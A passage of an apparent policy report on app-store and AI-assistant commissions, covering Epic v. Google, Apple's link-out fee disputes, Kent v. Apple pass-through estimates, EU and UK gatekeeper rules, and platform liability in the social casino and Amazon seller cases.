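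Google made deals of this kind with more than 20 large developers under a program called Project Hug. The best known deal, with Call of Duty maker Activision Blizzard, was worth about $360 million over three years. Google also shared store revenue with phone makers. It argued that the deals were ordinary incentives in its competition with Apple, and Google and Activision denied that their deal stopped Activision from opening a store. In December 2023 a jury sided with Epic, finding that Google had unlawfully tied its payment system to its store and that its agreements with developers and phone makers had unreasonably restrained trade. The Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict in July 2025.

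An assistant provider might face a similar choice with a retailer like Walmart, whose departure would make the assistant noticeably less useful. The provider could offer such a retailer special terms to keep it in the provider's checkout, without a rule against leaving.

### Developers and shops already keep ChatGPT at a distance

OpenAI's app program has drawn complaints about gatekeeping even though the company isn't publicly known to charge a commission on apps. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026) describes interviews with app makers six months after the program's launch. By then ChatGPT had more than 300 apps, but they were hidden away, and hesitant partner companies had limited what their apps could do.

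A commission can't easily explain why the apps were hard to find, since OpenAI would have earned nothing by hiding them. The company may have been slow to find a good place for them in a chatbot. The prospect of a commission could better explain the partners' caution, because a company that expects a platform to become powerful has good reason to keep its customers' accounts and payments on its own site before there is any fee to avoid.

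Retailers openly say they want customers to find them through AI assistants but buy on their own sites. In PYMNTS's *Retailers Steer AI Traffic Back to Own Checkouts* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report from August, an Ulta Beauty executive says the company is adding its shopping cart and loyalty program to Gemini because customers find its products there, but would still rather have them buy on its own website. "There's always a tax for engaging customers on other people's platforms," he said. The wedding company The Knot wants its vendors to appear in ChatGPT's answers but encourages couples to complete their bookings on its site, where it can use three decades of data to help them.

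Etsy found that people who discover products through ChatGPT tend to buy them on Etsy's website, which its product chief described as the beginning of a deeper relationship. Etsy takes a fee from its own sellers, so it knows what an intermediary can charge. For these retailers, the customer relationship may matter more than a 4% fee. A shop that pays no fee now but has to reach the same customer through ChatGPT every time could end up paying much more than one that pays $4 on a first sale and gains a regular customer.

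OpenAI lets apps link to outside checkouts only for physical goods, a rule that resembles Apple's restrictions. OpenAI may want to keep the option of charging a commission on other sales later, because a company can more easily add a commission to sales it has never allowed than to sales that sellers are used to making without one. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI may have wanted to avoid a dispute with Apple, since many people use ChatGPT on iPhones, where Apple has strict rules about selling digital goods.

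### What makes an assistant's commission easy or hard to avoid

Ordinary web links make it easy to avoid a commission. ChatGPT is useful for shopping partly because it sends people to other sites, and even without a link, a user can find a shop by its name. Banning links would make the assistant less useful, and an annoyed user can switch to Gemini far more easily than a Fortnite player can replace a phone. Avoidance is also easier for physical goods. Epic can't deliver a costume to an iPhone player without Apple's technology, but a potter can post a vase without OpenAI's help and can include a discount code for buying direct next time.

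A commission is harder to avoid when the product runs inside the assistant. If a tutoring app exists only as a ChatGPT plugin, OpenAI can remove it for breaking a payment rule, as Apple removed Fortnite. The tutoring company would lose its students as well as its listing, unless it had collected their email addresses.

A commission is hardest to avoid when the agent holds the user's payment details. When someone approves a purchase through ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's agent has already chosen the shop and filled the cart, so the user may never see the shop's website or its offer of 10% off for buying direct. OpenAI can also know about each purchase without asking the shop, so it has much less need for audits.

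If OpenAI later signed commission agreements with some shops, it could put pressure on the others without banning anything. Its agent might look first at shops that pay commission, or ask for an extra confirmation before buying from any other shop. Apple had to publish its rules for links and show its warning screen to every user, which gave Epic evidence to use in court. An agent's preference among checkouts could be much harder to detect.

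Users and shops would have some defenses. A user can tell the agent to buy directly from the maker, and an agent that refused would look unhelpful, so the commission is more likely to influence what the agent does by default. Shops can block agents, as United and Amazon have, but they then lose customers who rely on agents. An auditor could also adapt the Ninth Circuit's standard and check whether buying from a shop that pays no commission takes the same number of steps as buying from one that does.

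A provider can also learn about outside sales through advertising. A shop that asks OpenAI to aim its ads at people likely to buy generally has to report customers' purchases, because OpenAI uses those reports to learn which ads worked. The shop does this willingly because it gets better ads in return. If OpenAI wanted a percentage of sales on other companies' websites, it might find this easier than demanding to see their accounts.

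### Whether competition rules reach assistants

The US orders against Apple and Google don't bind OpenAI. Some other jurisdictions have written general rules for powerful platforms, but these were designed mostly for app stores, search engines and phones.

The EU's Digital Markets Act comes closest to covering assistants. Companies that the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers must let businesses promote other offers to customers free of charge, and can't force apps to use their payment systems. The Commission fined Apple €500 million in April 2025 for breaking the first rule. The act's list of services includes search engines and "virtual assistants", a term broad enough to include a chatbot that opens other companies' apps.

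However, a company's duties under the Digital Markets Act begin only after the Commission designates the particular service. ChatGPT was designated a very large search engine in August 2026 under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which doesn't impose these duties. That designation means ChatGPT's search feature has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which is also one of the thresholds for a gatekeeper. As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known Digital Markets Act designation of ChatGPT, or of any other chatbot in its own right. The duties are easier to apply to Google's AI Mode because it is part of Google Search, which the Commission designated in 2023.

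The UK's Competition and Markets Authority made a similar distinction in October 2025, when it gave Google's search business "strategic market status", the UK's version of gatekeeper designation. It included AI Overviews and AI Mode but left out the Gemini assistant, and said it would keep that exclusion under review. The status doesn't itself ban anti-steering rules, because the authority has to impose each requirement separately.

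Japan's smartphone law, which took full effect in December 2025, limits Apple's and Google's power to impose their own payment systems on apps. It covers operating systems, app stores, browsers and search engines. For now, the law is more likely to help OpenAI than to restrict it, because ChatGPT is an app that sells subscriptions through Apple's and Google's stores.

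## How large a commission is justified, and who pays it

Apple has charged or proposed commissions of 0% to 30% on sales from iPhone apps, depending on the country and on where the customer pays. Courts and companies have judged these rates by four standards.

| Standard | What the platform may charge | Example on a $10 digital purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | What it spends on supporting the sale | Almost nothing for a linked purchase, by Apple's own calculation |
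| Value | A share of what it adds to the developer's business | $1.50 for a linked purchase, under Apple's 2026 proposal |
| Competition | What developers would pay if they had good alternatives | $1 for an in-app purchase, according to a UK tribunal |
| Contract | Whatever the developer agreed to | $3 for an in-app purchase, under Apple's usual US terms |

The contract standard is the simplest, and is roughly why Epic had to pay Apple 30% of the sales it made through its unauthorized payment option. But a developer who wants to reach iPhone users has to accept more or less whatever Apple offers. Agreement is better evidence that a rate is fair when a business can easily refuse, as a shop could with Instant Checkout.

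### Cost or value: Apple's 15% proposal

When the Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding over Apple's 27% fee on linked purchases, it also suggested how the lower court might set a lawful fee. Under that suggestion, Apple could recover the costs "genuinely and reasonably necessary" for handling links and charge something for the intellectual property that links directly use. The charge for intellectual property should be reduced in proportion, because most of that property already supports in-app purchases. Apple could not charge for the security and privacy features it provides for links.

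In August 2026 Apple asked for considerably more: 15% for standard apps, 10% for subscription renewals and apps in certain partner programs, and 5% for developers who earn less than $1 million a year, according to MacRumors' *Apple Wants to Charge Developers Up to 15 Percent for Linking* (2026). Yet Subscription Insider's *Apple Proposes 15% Year-One Link-Out Fee, 10% on Subscription Renewals* (2026) reports that in the same filing Apple put the necessary costs at essentially zero as a percentage of linked sales. If supporting links cost Apple $2 million a year, for example, and customers spent $4 billion through them, a 0.05% fee would cover the cost.

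Apple argues that it should charge more because a percentage of revenue gives it a reason to keep investing in tools that help developers earn money. In the filing, quoted in *Apple Proposes 15% External Purchase Fee* (Tsai, 2026), Apple adds that it never intended its $99 annual fee to pay for this technology. The argument has some merit, since a company that could recover only the cost of its links would earn nothing from them by building better graphics software. But it only supports charging something, and doesn't show that the rate should be 15%.

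Apple also doesn't charge consistently for value. An app that earns millions from advertising pays only the $99 fee. The developer Jeff Johnson complains in Tsai's article that a minority of apps therefore pay for technology that all of them use. Customers have already paid Apple for the phone, too. In 2008, Steve Jobs seemed to base the commission on Apple's costs when he said "we don't intend to make money off the App Store" and hoped that the 30% would pay for running it.

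A more serious problem with the value standard is that access to customers becomes more valuable as alternatives disappear. If a store is the only way to reach 100 million people, a developer might give up nearly all its profit to stay there. A fee based on that value would reward the store for its lack of competition.

Apple's experts also calculated that developers accounting for most App Store revenue could profitably use links at the proposed rates, according to MLex's *Apple proposes 5% to 15% commissions on US linked-out app purchases* (2026). With card fees of 2.9% plus 30 cents, a developer would keep these amounts from a $10 monthly subscription:

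| Developer | Through Apple's payment system | Through a link, at the proposed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, subscriber's first year | $7.00 | $7.91 |
| Standard, after the first year | $8.50 | $8.41 |
| Earning under $1 million a year | $8.50 | $8.91 |

In the first year, the link would pay off for a standard developer unless more than about 11% of customers gave up on the way to the website. After the first year, it would lose the developer 9 cents a month, because the fixed 30-cent card charge is large relative to a small payment. On a $100 annual renewal, the developer would gain $1.80 by using the link. Developers may also value a direct relationship with customers, which Apple's expert left out of the calculations.

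Epic says Apple's own numbers justify a fee of zero. In mid-November, the two companies were still disputing which documents Apple had to hand over, and the court had not set a rate, according to Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026). Apple can't charge for linked purchases in the United States until the court sets one, unless the Supreme Court's decision in the contempt case changes that.

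### The rate under competition: Kent v. Apple

In *Dr. Rachael Kent v Apple Inc. and Apple Distribution International Ltd* (2025), the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal tried to work out what Apple would have charged if it had faced competition. Kent brought the case for about 36 million people who had paid for apps or digital content on Apple devices. In October, the tribunal found that Apple had abused its dominant position, partly by charging an excessive and unfair commission. It decided that anything Apple charged developers above 17.5% for distributing apps and 10% for in-app payments was an overcharge.

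The tribunal took the 10% figure from Paddle, which handles payments for software sellers. Paddle charges up to 10% and collects 6–7% on average. The tribunal chose the higher figure because Apple's brand and extra features would probably have let it charge more than its rivals.

The comparisons for distribution included Epic's own store, which charges 12%, and the PC game store Steam, which charges 20% on sales above a certain level. Epic's chief executive has said that 12% leaves the company about 5% of the price as profit, according to testimony by Lebsock (2024) for the law firm Hausfeld, which also represents Kent. The tribunal refused to use Google's Android store as a benchmark because Britain's competition authority had found that Google had market power too. Even if two dominant stores both charge 30%, competition might have produced a different rate.

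Estimating prices in a market that never existed takes some guesswork. Kent's economist put the competitive rate for payments at 9.1%, assuming Apple would keep half the market. Apple's economist ran the same model with other market shares and got 12.2% if Apple kept 70% and 21.3% if it kept 90%. The tribunal treated the model as an illustration and relied mainly on Paddle's prices. MacRumors' *Apple Appeals $1.8 Billion UK Antitrust Ruling Over App Store Fees* (2025) reports that the tribunal acknowledged using "informed guesswork".

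The Competition Appeal Tribunal refused Apple permission to appeal in November 2025, so Apple applied to the Court of Appeal. The court scheduled one hearing to decide whether to allow the appeal and, if so, to consider it (Zekaria, 2026, *Apple scheduled appeal bid to challenge UK class action ruling*). In July 2026 the tribunal ordered Apple to pay damages, in an amount still to be worked out, plus 8% annual interest. Kent had claimed between £1.2 billion and £2.2 billion, including interest. Apple doesn't have to pay until its appeals end, unless the tribunal orders otherwise. As of early December 2026, no Court of Appeal decision is publicly known.

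### New rates in Europe and at Google

Apple replaced several competing sets of EU terms with a single one on October 1, 2026. Apple (2026) lists these commissions on digital sales:

| How the customer gets the app and pays | Standard rate | Reduced rate |
|---|---|---|
| App Store, Apple's payment system | 26% | 15% |
| App Store, another payment system inside the app | 20% | 10% |
| App Store, link to a website | 15% | 10% |
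| Another app store or the web | 5% | None announced |

The reduced rates are for developers in Apple's small-business and partner programs. Apple says the vast majority of developers will pay 15% for in-app purchases.

Developers can now use other payment systems, but they don't always have much reason to. With the same card fees as before, a developer selling a $10 in-app purchase at the standard rate keeps $7.40 through Apple's payment system and $7.41 through another one. At the reduced rates, the developer keeps $8.50 through Apple and $8.41 through another system. Lower card fees in Europe could make the other system the better deal, but only by a few cents.

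Apple worked out these terms with the European Commission, and *Apple's long-running app store battle with the EU* (Lovejoy, 2026) reports that their dispute appears to be over. The rates are a compromise, so they are weak evidence of what Apple's services cost or what rates competition would produce.

Google lowered its Play Store fees in March 2026, but according to MacRumors, its US rates for linked purchases are still higher than those Apple has proposed. In September, Google won approval for a £260 million settlement with UK app developers who had accused it of charging excessive commissions (Law360's *Google Wins Approval For £260M Deal To End App-Fee Claim*). A separate claim for more than £1 billion went to trial in London the next month (Law360's *Google Accused Of Restricting App Market At £1B Trial*).

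### Whether the commission reaches the price

The developer hands over the commission, but customers may pay part of it through higher prices. Economists call this part the pass-through.

Suppose an app has 20 − *p* customers at a price of *p* dollars, so each $1 increase loses one customer. Each customer costs $4 to serve. With no commission, the developer maximizes profit by charging $12, which brings in eight customers and $64 in profit.

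If a store keeps 30%, the developer receives 70 cents of every dollar and must charge $5.71 to recover its $4 cost. The developer's best price is halfway between that break-even price and $20, the price at which no one buys, so it rises to $12.86. For a commission *t*, the best price is 10 + 2/(1 − *t*).

| Commission | Best price, $4 unit cost | Developer's profit | Best price, no unit cost | Developer's profit |
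|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $12.00 | $64.00 | $10.00 | $100 |
| 30% | $12.86 | $35.71 | $10.00 | $70 |
| 50% | $14.00 | $18.00 | $10.00 | $50 |

At 30%, the store collects $3.86 on each sale. The customer pays 86 cents of this through the higher price, and the developer pays the rest.

If an extra customer costs nothing to serve, the commission doesn't change the price. The developer charges whatever brings in the most revenue, which is $10 whether it keeps all of that revenue or half.

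An offline puzzle game has almost no unit cost, while an AI tutor might need $4 of computing a month for each subscriber. A 30% commission would raise the tutor's best price by 86 cents at that cost, and by $1.71 if the computing cost $8. Commissions should therefore raise the prices of AI products more than those of ordinary apps, although the difference will shrink if computing gets cheaper.

Music streaming may be the closest existing comparison, because streaming services owe royalties on the songs people play. According to Kent's lawyers, the European Commission found that Spotify had passed on 90–95% of Apple's commission. Apple disputed how much weight the finding deserved, but the UK tribunal concluded from Apple's correspondence that the company knew streaming services passed on some of the commission.

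The result also depends on how customers respond to prices. If each 1% increase in price always lost about 1.5% of customers, the best price with a $4 unit cost would again be $12 without a commission, but a 30% commission would raise it to $17.14. Customers would then pay the store's entire $5.14 commission on each sale through the higher price. So economists need to look at what developers actually did.

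### What happened when commissions fell

Much of the evidence comes from experts whom one side of a dispute hired.

| Evidence | Paid for by | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Hitt's analysis of four Apple commission cuts, 2016–2021 | Apple | The vast majority of products did not get cheaper |
| Study released during Apple's EU dispute, November 2025 | Apple | Commissions have little effect on app prices |
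| Singer's models of demand for apps | Kent's side | Developers passed on 50–91% |
| Singer's analysis of a 2015 sales tax change | Kent's side | More than 100% passed on, a result he treated with caution |
| Investigation of music streaming | European Commission | Spotify passed on 90–95% |

Hitt's evidence is the most direct because it covers real cuts in Apple's commission. Apple reduced its rate for subscriptions after their first year and introduced a program for video services in 2016, then cut the rate for small developers in 2020 and for news apps in 2021. A small developer who kept charging $10 after the 2020 cut would have received $8.50 instead of $7, or 21% more per sale. 9to5Mac reports that Apple presented its 2025 study as further proof that commissions barely affect prices.

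However, the effect of a commission cut for small developers may be poor evidence of what a cut for everyone would do. Howell, a developer who testified as Kent's industry expert, said that small developers usually copy the prices of similar apps, while large ones base theirs on costs and market research. If Apple lowers its fee only for small developers, the companies whose prices they copy have no reason to charge less. Some developers also charge the same price on every platform, so a lower commission on one platform may have little effect on their prices.

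Singer's estimates also have weaknesses. He agreed that price explained less than 1% of the variation in his data, and Apple's lawyers pointed out that a US judge had rejected the same evidence. In the 2015 tax example, Apple had changed the price levels that developers could choose from, so the episode is weak evidence of how developers respond to a commission.

The Competition Appeal Tribunal says it settled on 50% after weighing economic theory, both experts' studies, the Spotify decision, Apple's internal documents and Howell's testimony. Howell had expected some developers to cut prices and others to spend the money on improving their apps. Nobody measured the 50%, but it is a reasonable compromise given the evidence.

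That number also affects who can recover the money. If Apple charged 30% on a £10 in-app purchase when it should have charged 10%, the overcharge was £2, and Kent's side can claim £1 of it. Developers have a separate £785 million class action. Law360's *Apple Loses Bid To Decertify £785M App Store Class Action* reports that Apple failed to have it thrown out in June 2026. The tribunal refused permission to appeal that decision in *Dr Sean Ennis v Apple Inc and Others* (2026). If Apple proved that developers passed on none of its commission, it would owe Kent's side nothing, but it would strengthen the developers' argument that they bore all of it.

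US link-outs should provide a better test. Since April 2025, Apple's fee on linked purchases has been zero for both large and small developers, and customers can compare in-app and linked prices. Apple called the zero fee a "windfall" for developers when it asked the Supreme Court to pause the case. That would be true if developers had kept their old prices, but Apple was making a legal request, not reporting a study of prices. Developers might also hesitate to offer a permanent discount while a court could approve a 15% fee at any time.

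### Two commissions on one sale

A developer that sells through an assistant could owe two commissions. Suppose someone using ChatGPT on an iPhone buys a $10 pack of lessons from a tutoring app that runs inside ChatGPT. If Apple kept 30% and OpenAI kept 20% of the full price, Apple would get $3, OpenAI $2 and the developer $5. If the developer spent $4 on computing, it would have $1 left for everything else. OpenAI isn't publicly known to charge such a commission.

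The contract would need to specify what the 20% applies to. If OpenAI took 20% of the $7 left after Apple's commission, it would get $1.40 and the developer $5.60. Apple could also charge less, since some ChatGPT apps might qualify for the reduced rates in its Mini Apps Partner Program, which is for small programs that run inside a larger app. If Apple took 15% and OpenAI took 20% of the full price, the developer would keep $6.50.

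The second commission also reduces the first platform's income. In the pricing model with a $4 unit cost, adding a 20% assistant fee to a 30% store fee raises the price from $12.86 to $14. Fewer people buy, so the store's income falls from $27.55 to $25.20. The developer's profit falls by about half, from $35.71 to $18, and the assistant provider earns $16.80. Neither the provider nor the store has a reason to consider the other's loss when setting its own rate, so together they may charge more than a single company that owned both would.

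OpenAI also pays this kind of commission. When someone in the United States subscribes to ChatGPT Plus for $20 a month through Apple's payment system, Apple's standard commission is $6 a month in the first year and $3 after that. OpenAI can now send American subscribers to its website instead and owe Apple nothing, although, according to Indie Tooling, apps must still offer Apple's payment system for the same digital items. If OpenAI argued that Apple should charge only for its costs, developers could make the same argument about a commission OpenAI charged in ChatGPT.

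### Whether 4% is a lot

The gap between OpenAI's 4% fee and Amazon's 8–15% is smaller than it looks, because Amazon's fee includes card processing and OpenAI's didn't. Leaving aside Amazon's charges for advertising, storage and delivery, the shop would keep these amounts from a $100 vase:

| Where the vase sells | Fees | Shop keeps if the vase costs $70 | Shop keeps if it costs $90 |
|---|---|---|---|
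| Shop's own website | $3.20 | $26.80 | $6.80 |
| ChatGPT, at 4% | $7.20 | $22.80 | $2.80 |
| Amazon, at 8% | $8.00 | $22.00 | $2.00 |
| Amazon, at 15% | $15.00 | $15.00 | A loss of $5 |

At Amazon's lowest rate, the shop keeps only 80 cents less than it would through ChatGPT. If the vase costs the shop $90, the 4% fee would take 59% of its profit on the sale.

The fee is easier to justify when ChatGPT brings in customers who would not have found the shop otherwise. On a $70 vase, the shop gains from accepting the 4% fee if more than about 15% of its ChatGPT sales are new business. At Amazon's 15% fee, that share would have to exceed 44%. A shop would struggle to measure this share because it can't observe what its ChatGPT customers would have done without ChatGPT.

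The shop could raise its price to recover part of the fee. If it lost customers at a steady rate as the price rose, as in the pricing model, the best increase on the $70 vase would be about $1.46, ignoring card fees. If it charges the same price everywhere, all its customers would pay a smaller increase, including those who have never used ChatGPT.

The competition standard is hard to apply to assistants because the fees that could serve as comparisons vary so much. Google and Microsoft charged shops nothing in early 2026, card processing costs about 3%, Amazon charges 8–15%, and the successful advertiser that OpenAI cited probably spent about 33% of its sales on ads. The UK tribunal dealt with a similar problem by setting separate rates for distribution and payment. An assistant provider could likewise charge one fee for finding a customer and another for taking the payment. Shops could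 then compare the first fee with the cost of advertising and the second with a card processor's fee.

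## Whether taking a cut makes the provider legally responsible

Suppose the $100 vase from the pottery shop has lead in its glaze and makes a customer ill. The customer can sue the shop, but the shop may have closed or have no money. A company that kept $4 of the price would then be an obvious target.

In the United States, taking a share of revenue is rarely enough to make a company liable. Courts look mainly at what the company did in return for the money. The customer's lawyer could try four arguments:

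| The provider as | What the customer would argue | Whether a revenue share matters |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | The provider spread someone else's harmful content | Very little, because US law protects platforms even when they earn money from the content |
| Seller | The provider was one of the businesses that sold a defective product | Somewhat, because some courts count the fee among several factors |
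| Knowing helper | The provider knowingly helped someone else do wrong | Somewhat, as evidence of a motive or an unusually close relationship |
| Component maker | The provider supplied a defective part, or helped build a part into a defective product | Very little, because a provider that charges for use faces the same claim |

The lawsuits that have tested the effect of a commission most directly are about simulated slot machines.

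### The social casino lawsuits

A social casino is an app that imitates the slot machines in a real casino. Players start with free virtual chips. When these run out, they can wait for more or buy them, but they can never exchange chips for money. Since 2021, players from around the United States have been suing Apple, Google and Meta, whose stores offer these apps, handle the chip purchases and keep 30% of the price. The players argue that the games are illegal gambling in their states.

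The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2025) describes the players' allegations. One player estimates spending $220,000 and twice borrowed against a house to pay off credit card debt. Another spent about $30,000 and fell behind on rent and car payments, and several reported playing for thirty or more hours a week. The players say that developers design the apps to have this effect. For example, developers have patented "dynamic paytables", which change a slot machine's payouts based on how long someone has been playing. One developer explained that people tend to play longer if the payouts rise as they play.

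In Edelson PC's *Plaintiffs-Appellees' Response Brief* (2026), the players' lawyers say spending on social casino chips is about $6 billion a year. They cite an app that took in $400 million, of which the platforms kept $120 million. No court has yet tested these allegations at trial.

In 2022 the judge, Edward Davila, sorted the players' case into three theories:

- **Promotion:** the platforms are liable for promoting casino apps in their stores.
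- **Business support:** the platforms are liable for helping developers increase engagement and revenue, for example by sharing data about users.
- **Payment processing:** the platforms are liable for handling the chip purchases from which they take their commission.

Davila ruled that Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for other people's content, blocked the promotion and business support theories but not the payment processing theory. So the law protected the platforms when they helped casino developers earn more, which is the kind of help a revenue share is supposed to encourage.

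The Ninth Circuit dismissed the first appeal in May 2024 without deciding whether Davila was right, because he had ruled on theories rather than on each of the players' claims. The platforms then tried again to have the payment processing theory thrown out, and Davila refused again on September 30, 2025.

### The test from Calise v. Meta

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, partly out of fear that removing some offensive posts would make a website liable for the ones it missed. Under the law, no online service shall be treated as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. To use this protection, a company must show that it runs an online service, that the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and that the information came from someone else. In the casino cases, the two sides dispute only whether the claims treat the platforms as publishers.

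The Ninth Circuit set out how to decide this in *Calise v. Meta* (2024), a case about scam ads on Facebook. A court asks two questions:

1. Where does the company's legal duty come from? If it comes from the company's role as a publisher, Section 230 blocks the claim.
2. What does the duty require the company to do? If the company can comply only by monitoring other people's content, Section 230 also blocks the claim.

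The players said the platforms had a duty not to process payments for illegal gambling, and Davila first considered whether that duty came from publishing. Publishing means reviewing and editing other people's material and deciding whether to publish it. Davila saw payment processing as a generic business activity, like hiring workers or paying taxes. PayPal and Stripe would have the same duty even though they don't publish apps, so he concluded that the duty didn't come from publishing.

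Davila then asked whether the platforms would have to monitor content. They said they would, because there is no official list of casino apps and they could identify illegal purchases only by looking at the apps. He replied that they could stop processing payments altogether and let developers use other companies. He accepted that this might cost each platform billions of dollars, but the Ninth Circuit had already held in *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019) that monitoring isn't necessary merely because it is the most practical way to comply.

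Davila admitted that another court might disagree, since no earlier case explained how to tell when monitoring is necessary. He also thought the test might be self-contradictory. In *Calise*, the Ninth Circuit let users enforce Meta's contractual promise to police its ads, but Meta can hardly police ads without monitoring them.

This reasoning doesn't depend on the size of the commission. A platform that processed chip purchases for a flat 50 cents, or for free, would have the same duty. Earning money from harmful content also doesn't by itself remove Section 230 protection. Meta earned money from the scam ads in *Calise*, but the Ninth Circuit still blocked the unjust enrichment claim because that money came from publishing ads.

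### When the 30% mattered

After getting past Section 230, the players still had to show that some law made the platforms liable, and most of their claims failed at that point.

Many states have old laws that let people recover gambling losses from the "winner". Davila held that under the laws of nine states, a company that risks nothing on a game can't be its winner. When a player buys $100 of chips, the platform keeps $30 whether the player then wins or loses. The players argued that the platforms still had a stake, since someone who wins a lot of chips will buy fewer later, but he found this too speculative. He also held that the laws of 16 states cover only money lost in a game or a bet, and that players paid for their chips before any betting began.

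Kentucky was different because its highest court counts anyone who takes "any portion of the amount lost" as a winner, so the commission itself may make a platform liable there. Davila found that the 30% cut could plausibly meet that definition and let the Kentucky claims against Google and Meta proceed.

The players also accused the platforms of racketeering. Davila dismissed that claim partly because a company that only processes payments doesn't help run the casino. Most of the remaining claims are under state consumer protection laws, including those of seven states in Apple's case. According to The Star's *Apple, Google, Meta must face lawsuits over casino-style gambling apps* (2025), the players want triple damages. Davila has only assumed that the games are illegal gambling, because the platforms haven't yet contested it.

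### The appeal

Davila allowed the platforms to appeal immediately. In its April brief, Apple (2026) argues that he misunderstood what publishers do. It says a publisher collects money for a work, keeps a cut and passes the rest to the work's creator, and that Apple does the same with chips. Congress has written several exceptions into Section 230, but none for content that people pay for.

Apple also points out that the players don't object when it processes a subscription to the *New York Times*. Apple's role in that sale is identical, so only the content of the casino app could make the sale of chips illegal.

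The players compare the platforms to a casino's "cashier's cage", the counter where gamblers exchange money for chips. They aren't asking Apple to remove or change any app. Apple could keep publishing a casino app with its purchases switched off.

Both sides rely on *HomeAway*. Santa Monica had barred rental websites from completing bookings for unlicensed homes. The websites published the listings and earned a fee on each booking, much as Apple does with apps, but the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 didn't protect the bookings. Apple replies that a house isn't information, and that the websites could check an address against the city's list. Apple has no such list for casino apps, some of which contain more than 200 games. It would have to examine each app, keep up with every change, apply the laws of 50 states and track where each player was.

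Edelson PC responds that selling chips shouldn't turn gambling into publishing. It argues that renting a house still wouldn't have been publishing if the rental websites had sold digital tokens that guests exchanged for nights in unlicensed homes.

Both sides cite *Coffee v. Google* (2022), a ruling about loot boxes, which are packages of random items that players buy in games. The players had bought virtual currency through Google and later spent it on loot boxes inside the game. The judge held that Section 230 blocked their claims, which helps Apple. But the judge also wrote that a claim about Google processing the loot box sales themselves, and keeping 30%, would not rest solely on publishing. That helps the casino players, although they too bought virtual currency first and then gambled with it.

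The players seem to have the better argument about where the duty comes from, because a ban on handling gambling payments could apply to a company that publishes nothing. Apple's best reply is that courts have rejected claims against card companies that processed payments for online gambling, even when gamblers could win real money. If no law makes a payment company liable, the players are in effect suing Apple for running the store. This argument may be a good reason for Apple to win eventually, but it is more about gambling law than Section 230.

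Apple's argument about monitoring is stronger. In an earlier case, the Ninth Circuit blocked a claim that the dating app Grindr should have stopped adults from contacting minors, because Grindr would have had to monitor messages. Grindr could have avoided monitoring by dropping the feature that matched people by location. If shutting down a whole feature always counts as an alternative, monitoring will almost never be necessary. The players suggest the smaller step of checking the developers who ask Apple to process payments, but someone at Apple would still have to look at the games to know what the chips were for.

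The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) supports the players. It argues that Section 230 should block a claim only if the duty at issue both comes from publishing and requires the company to monitor and remove content. If the judges agree, the players could win even if Apple is right about monitoring. EPIC's *In re* lists EPIC's brief of July 17, 2026 as the latest filing in the case. As of early December, no oral argument or decision is publicly known.

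Other companies may have to wait much longer to appeal. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled in a different case, *California v. Meta*, that a company can't automatically appeal as soon as a judge rejects its Section 230 defense. According to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*, the court reasoned that Section 230 can protect a company from liability but not from being sued. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticizes the decision for exposing websites of all sizes to long and expensive lawsuits. An assistant provider in the same position might have to hand over internal documents about what it earned from a harmful product before a higher court considered whether the case should continue.

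### A commission without payment processing

With Instant Checkout, OpenAI took a commission but didn't process the payment, because the shop charged the customer's card. OpenAI takes no cut with ChatGPT Wallet, but its agent helps make the payment. Under Davila's reasoning, Wallet might therefore expose OpenAI to more liability than Instant Checkout did.

Apple's proposed fee on linked purchases raises the same question. Suppose a casino app sends a player to its website, Stripe processes a $100 chip purchase, and Apple later bills the developer $15. The players could argue that Apple profited from illegal gambling. Apple could say the developer was paying for access to customers, much as advertisers pay Meta. It could add that *Calise* protected Meta's income from ads. Apple would probably have the better argument in most states. In Kentucky, Apple might still count as a winner because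 it would have taken part of what the player lost.

If the players win their appeal, platforms may have a reason to stop processing risky payments while still charging a commission on them. That would reduce the platforms' legal risk without making the products safer, and customers would lose access to the platforms' refund systems.

A royalty is further from anything Davila considered. Suppose a developer builds lease-drafting software with an assistant, sells it on its own website and owes the provider 5% of sales. The provider neither publishes the software nor handles the payments. If a faulty lease costs a landlord $50,000, Section 230 might not protect the provider, because the landlord would be complaining about the provider's own technology, but the landlord would still need legal grounds for holding the provider responsible.

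The closest comparison may be to companies that license their brand names to manufacturers. When a licensed product injures someone, American courts have generally asked whether the brand's owner took a substantial part in designing, making or distributing it. Receiving royalties hasn't usually been enough to make the owner liable. A provider that tested the lease software and told the developer how to build it would be easier to hold liable than one that only collected its 5% share.

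### Whether a marketplace is a seller

The customer with the contaminated vase might do better by arguing that the provider sold it. In most states, a business that sells a defective product can be liable for injuries even if it was careful, a rule known as strict liability. Injured customers have used this rule against Amazon, with mixed results. In each of these four cases, an outside seller had listed the product on Amazon's website:

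| Case | What happened | Who shipped it | Was Amazon liable as a seller? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Oberdorf* (Third Circuit, 2019) | A dog collar broke, and the leash flew back and blinded a woman in one eye | The outside seller | Yes, but the full court later set the ruling aside |
| *Bolger* (California Court of Appeal, 2020) | A laptop battery exploded and burned a woman | Amazon | It could be |
| *Loomis* (California Court of Appeal, 2021) | A hoverboard caught fire and burned a woman | The outside seller | It could be |
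| *McMillan* (Texas Supreme Court, 2021) | A toddler swallowed a battery from a remote control | Amazon | No |

In *Oberdorf*, nobody could find the company that had sold the collar. Two of the three judges held that Amazon was a seller under Pennsylvania law. They considered whether anyone else could compensate the victim, whether liability would encourage safety, whether Amazon could keep dangerous products out of circulation, and whether it could spread the cost of injuries. Amazon's commission mattered to spreading the cost because Amazon could charge risky sellers more. The full Third Circuit set the decision aside and asked Pennsylvania's highest court for guidance, but the parties settled before that court answered.

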